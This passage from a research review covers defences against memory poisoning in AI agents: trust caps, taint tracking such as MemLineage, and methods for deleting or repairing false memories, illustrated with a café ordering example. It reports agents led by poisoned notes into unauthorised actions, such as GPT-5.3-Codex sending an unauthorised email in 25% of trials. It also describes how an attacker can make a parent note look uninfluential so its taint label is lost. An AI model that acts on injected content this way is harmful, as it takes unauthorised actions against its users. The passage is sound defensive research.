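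The cap fails if a false claim passes through a trusted tool. For example, a search tool might summarise an attacker's web page. When Singh gave the summary the tool's high trust level, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The success rate returned to 0% when the summary kept the page's low trust level.

Taint tracking means keeping an untrusted label attached to content when it is copied or rewritten. Singh assigned the correct labels in the simulation rather than building a system to track them. The 0% figure therefore shows that the cap would work if the labels were right. The simulation didn't test whether software can keep them right, which Singh considers the harder problem.

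Even with correct labels, the cap blocks true corrections. When Singh sent accurate updates through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, the system's accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%. Accuracy was 88% with few conflicting reports and 21% with many. This drop is unsurprising because, at a trust level of 0.3, the formula counts a correction as evidence against what it states, even when the correction is true.

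### Carrying a label from one session to the next

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, did build a form of taint tracking. Their system, MemLineage, records which earlier notes the model had in view when it wrote a new one. It gives each of those parent notes a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new note. Each note also has a risk level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content. A new note takes the highest risk level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

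risk(new note) = max { risk(parent) : weight(parent) > τ }

If the café owner's agent summarises the catalogue, the Northgate note would get the catalogue's risk level of 3, because the catalogue would be a heavily weighted parent. A cryptographic signature protects the record from changes between sessions. Weeks later, when the agent tries to place an order based on the note, the software can refuse or ask the owner. The agent can still use the note to answer a harmless question about coffee suppliers.

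Signatures alone would not be enough, because they only confirm who wrote a note, and the agent itself wrote the Northgate note. In a test with three types of attack, signatures stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. That test used fixed scripts instead of a live model, so it mainly confirms that the rules work as designed.

Ouyang and Hou also ran a two-session attack on live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent an unauthorised email in 5 of 20 trials (25%), and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither model sent one. With so few trials, the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

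Tracking individual values is less disruptive than blocking every sensitive action while any untrusted text is in view. Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted information. Blocking every sensitive action allowed none of the tasks to be completed. Checking each part of an action separately allowed nine to be completed and blocked the attacker's values in all 13. For example, if a false message supplied the recipient of a payment, the software could instead use the recipient named on a trusted bill.

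The label can still get lost. Suppose the judged influence of each note on the next is 0.9 at the first rewrite and falls by 30% with each later one. By the fifth rewrite it is about 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, the previous note no longer counts as a parent, and MemLineage treats the new note as trusted. The same happens if the system never records the parent, or if an attacker makes the parent's influence look small.

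Operators can close these gaps with stricter settings, but those settings also affect harmless notes. Refusing sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parent stops attacks that hide the source, but it also blocks a reminder that the user wrote directly, because that has no parent either. Counting every note in view as a full parent would keep the untrusted label through any number of rewrites, but it would also apply the label to many harmless notes.

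### Removing a false note and what followed from it

Deleting a false note is hard because every copy has to be found. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a false item. None of the false items that models had saved remained in memory when notes had source labels, but 67% to 93% remained without labels, because those notes did not record where they came from.

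Motwani did not measure how much true information was also lost. The labels covered whole sessions, so a true fact from the same session as a false document would have been lost too. A note that merges the owner's statement with a line from a bad source creates a similar problem, because it lists both as sources.

*memorywire* (2026), a paper on a memory format of the same name, compares seven recovery methods on a benchmark the format's developers built. It reports that deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing. However, no automatic method could remove a malicious instruction from an otherwise accurate note from a trusted source without destroying the accurate part. The format sets such notes aside for a person to review.

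Agents that repair their own memory often lose harmless memories as well. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious memories in 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, and gave each agent a neutral prompt that did not identify the malicious memory. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agent removed or neutralised that memory and kept every harmless one it was supposed to keep. Results differed by up to 41 percentage points between memory systems in otherwise matched comparisons.

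Safeguards also have to identify which notes are false. *MemAudit* (2026) starts after an agent has done something harmful. It estimates how much each memory contributed to the result, looks for memories that don't fit with the rest, and ranks the most suspicious ones for removal. In tests on question answering and longer tasks, this made attacks succeed much less often. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a method based on human forgetting, in which suspicious notes gradually lose influence while harmless ones grow stronger.

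Deleting the original note may leave its consequences in place, such as the second note that records the café's purchase from Northgate. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that starts from a known false memory and uses the agent's records to trace everything the agent based on it. The method keeps a conclusion if it has separate support, such as a trusted price list that also favours Northgate. Support that depends on the false memory doesn't count, so the purchase could not justify the preference that caused it. The agent then repeats only the steps it needs to correct its answer.

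In 150 test cases, this method produced the right answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. It kept every harmless memory and needed 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original error came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language-model judge. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the narrower repair, which repeats less of the agent's work. Some of what it leaves unchanged may still contain the error.

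The check for separate support can also pass a plan because one trusted source supports part of it, even if nothing trustworthy supports the rest. The method repairs only the agent's own records, so it can't cancel a payment that has already gone out.

All of this requires the agent to have recorded its sources from the start. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from source to action. They also note that such a record can show that a memory influenced a decision without showing that it justified the decision. For example, an agent could correctly trace its coffee order back to the Northgate line and still have no good reason to buy there.
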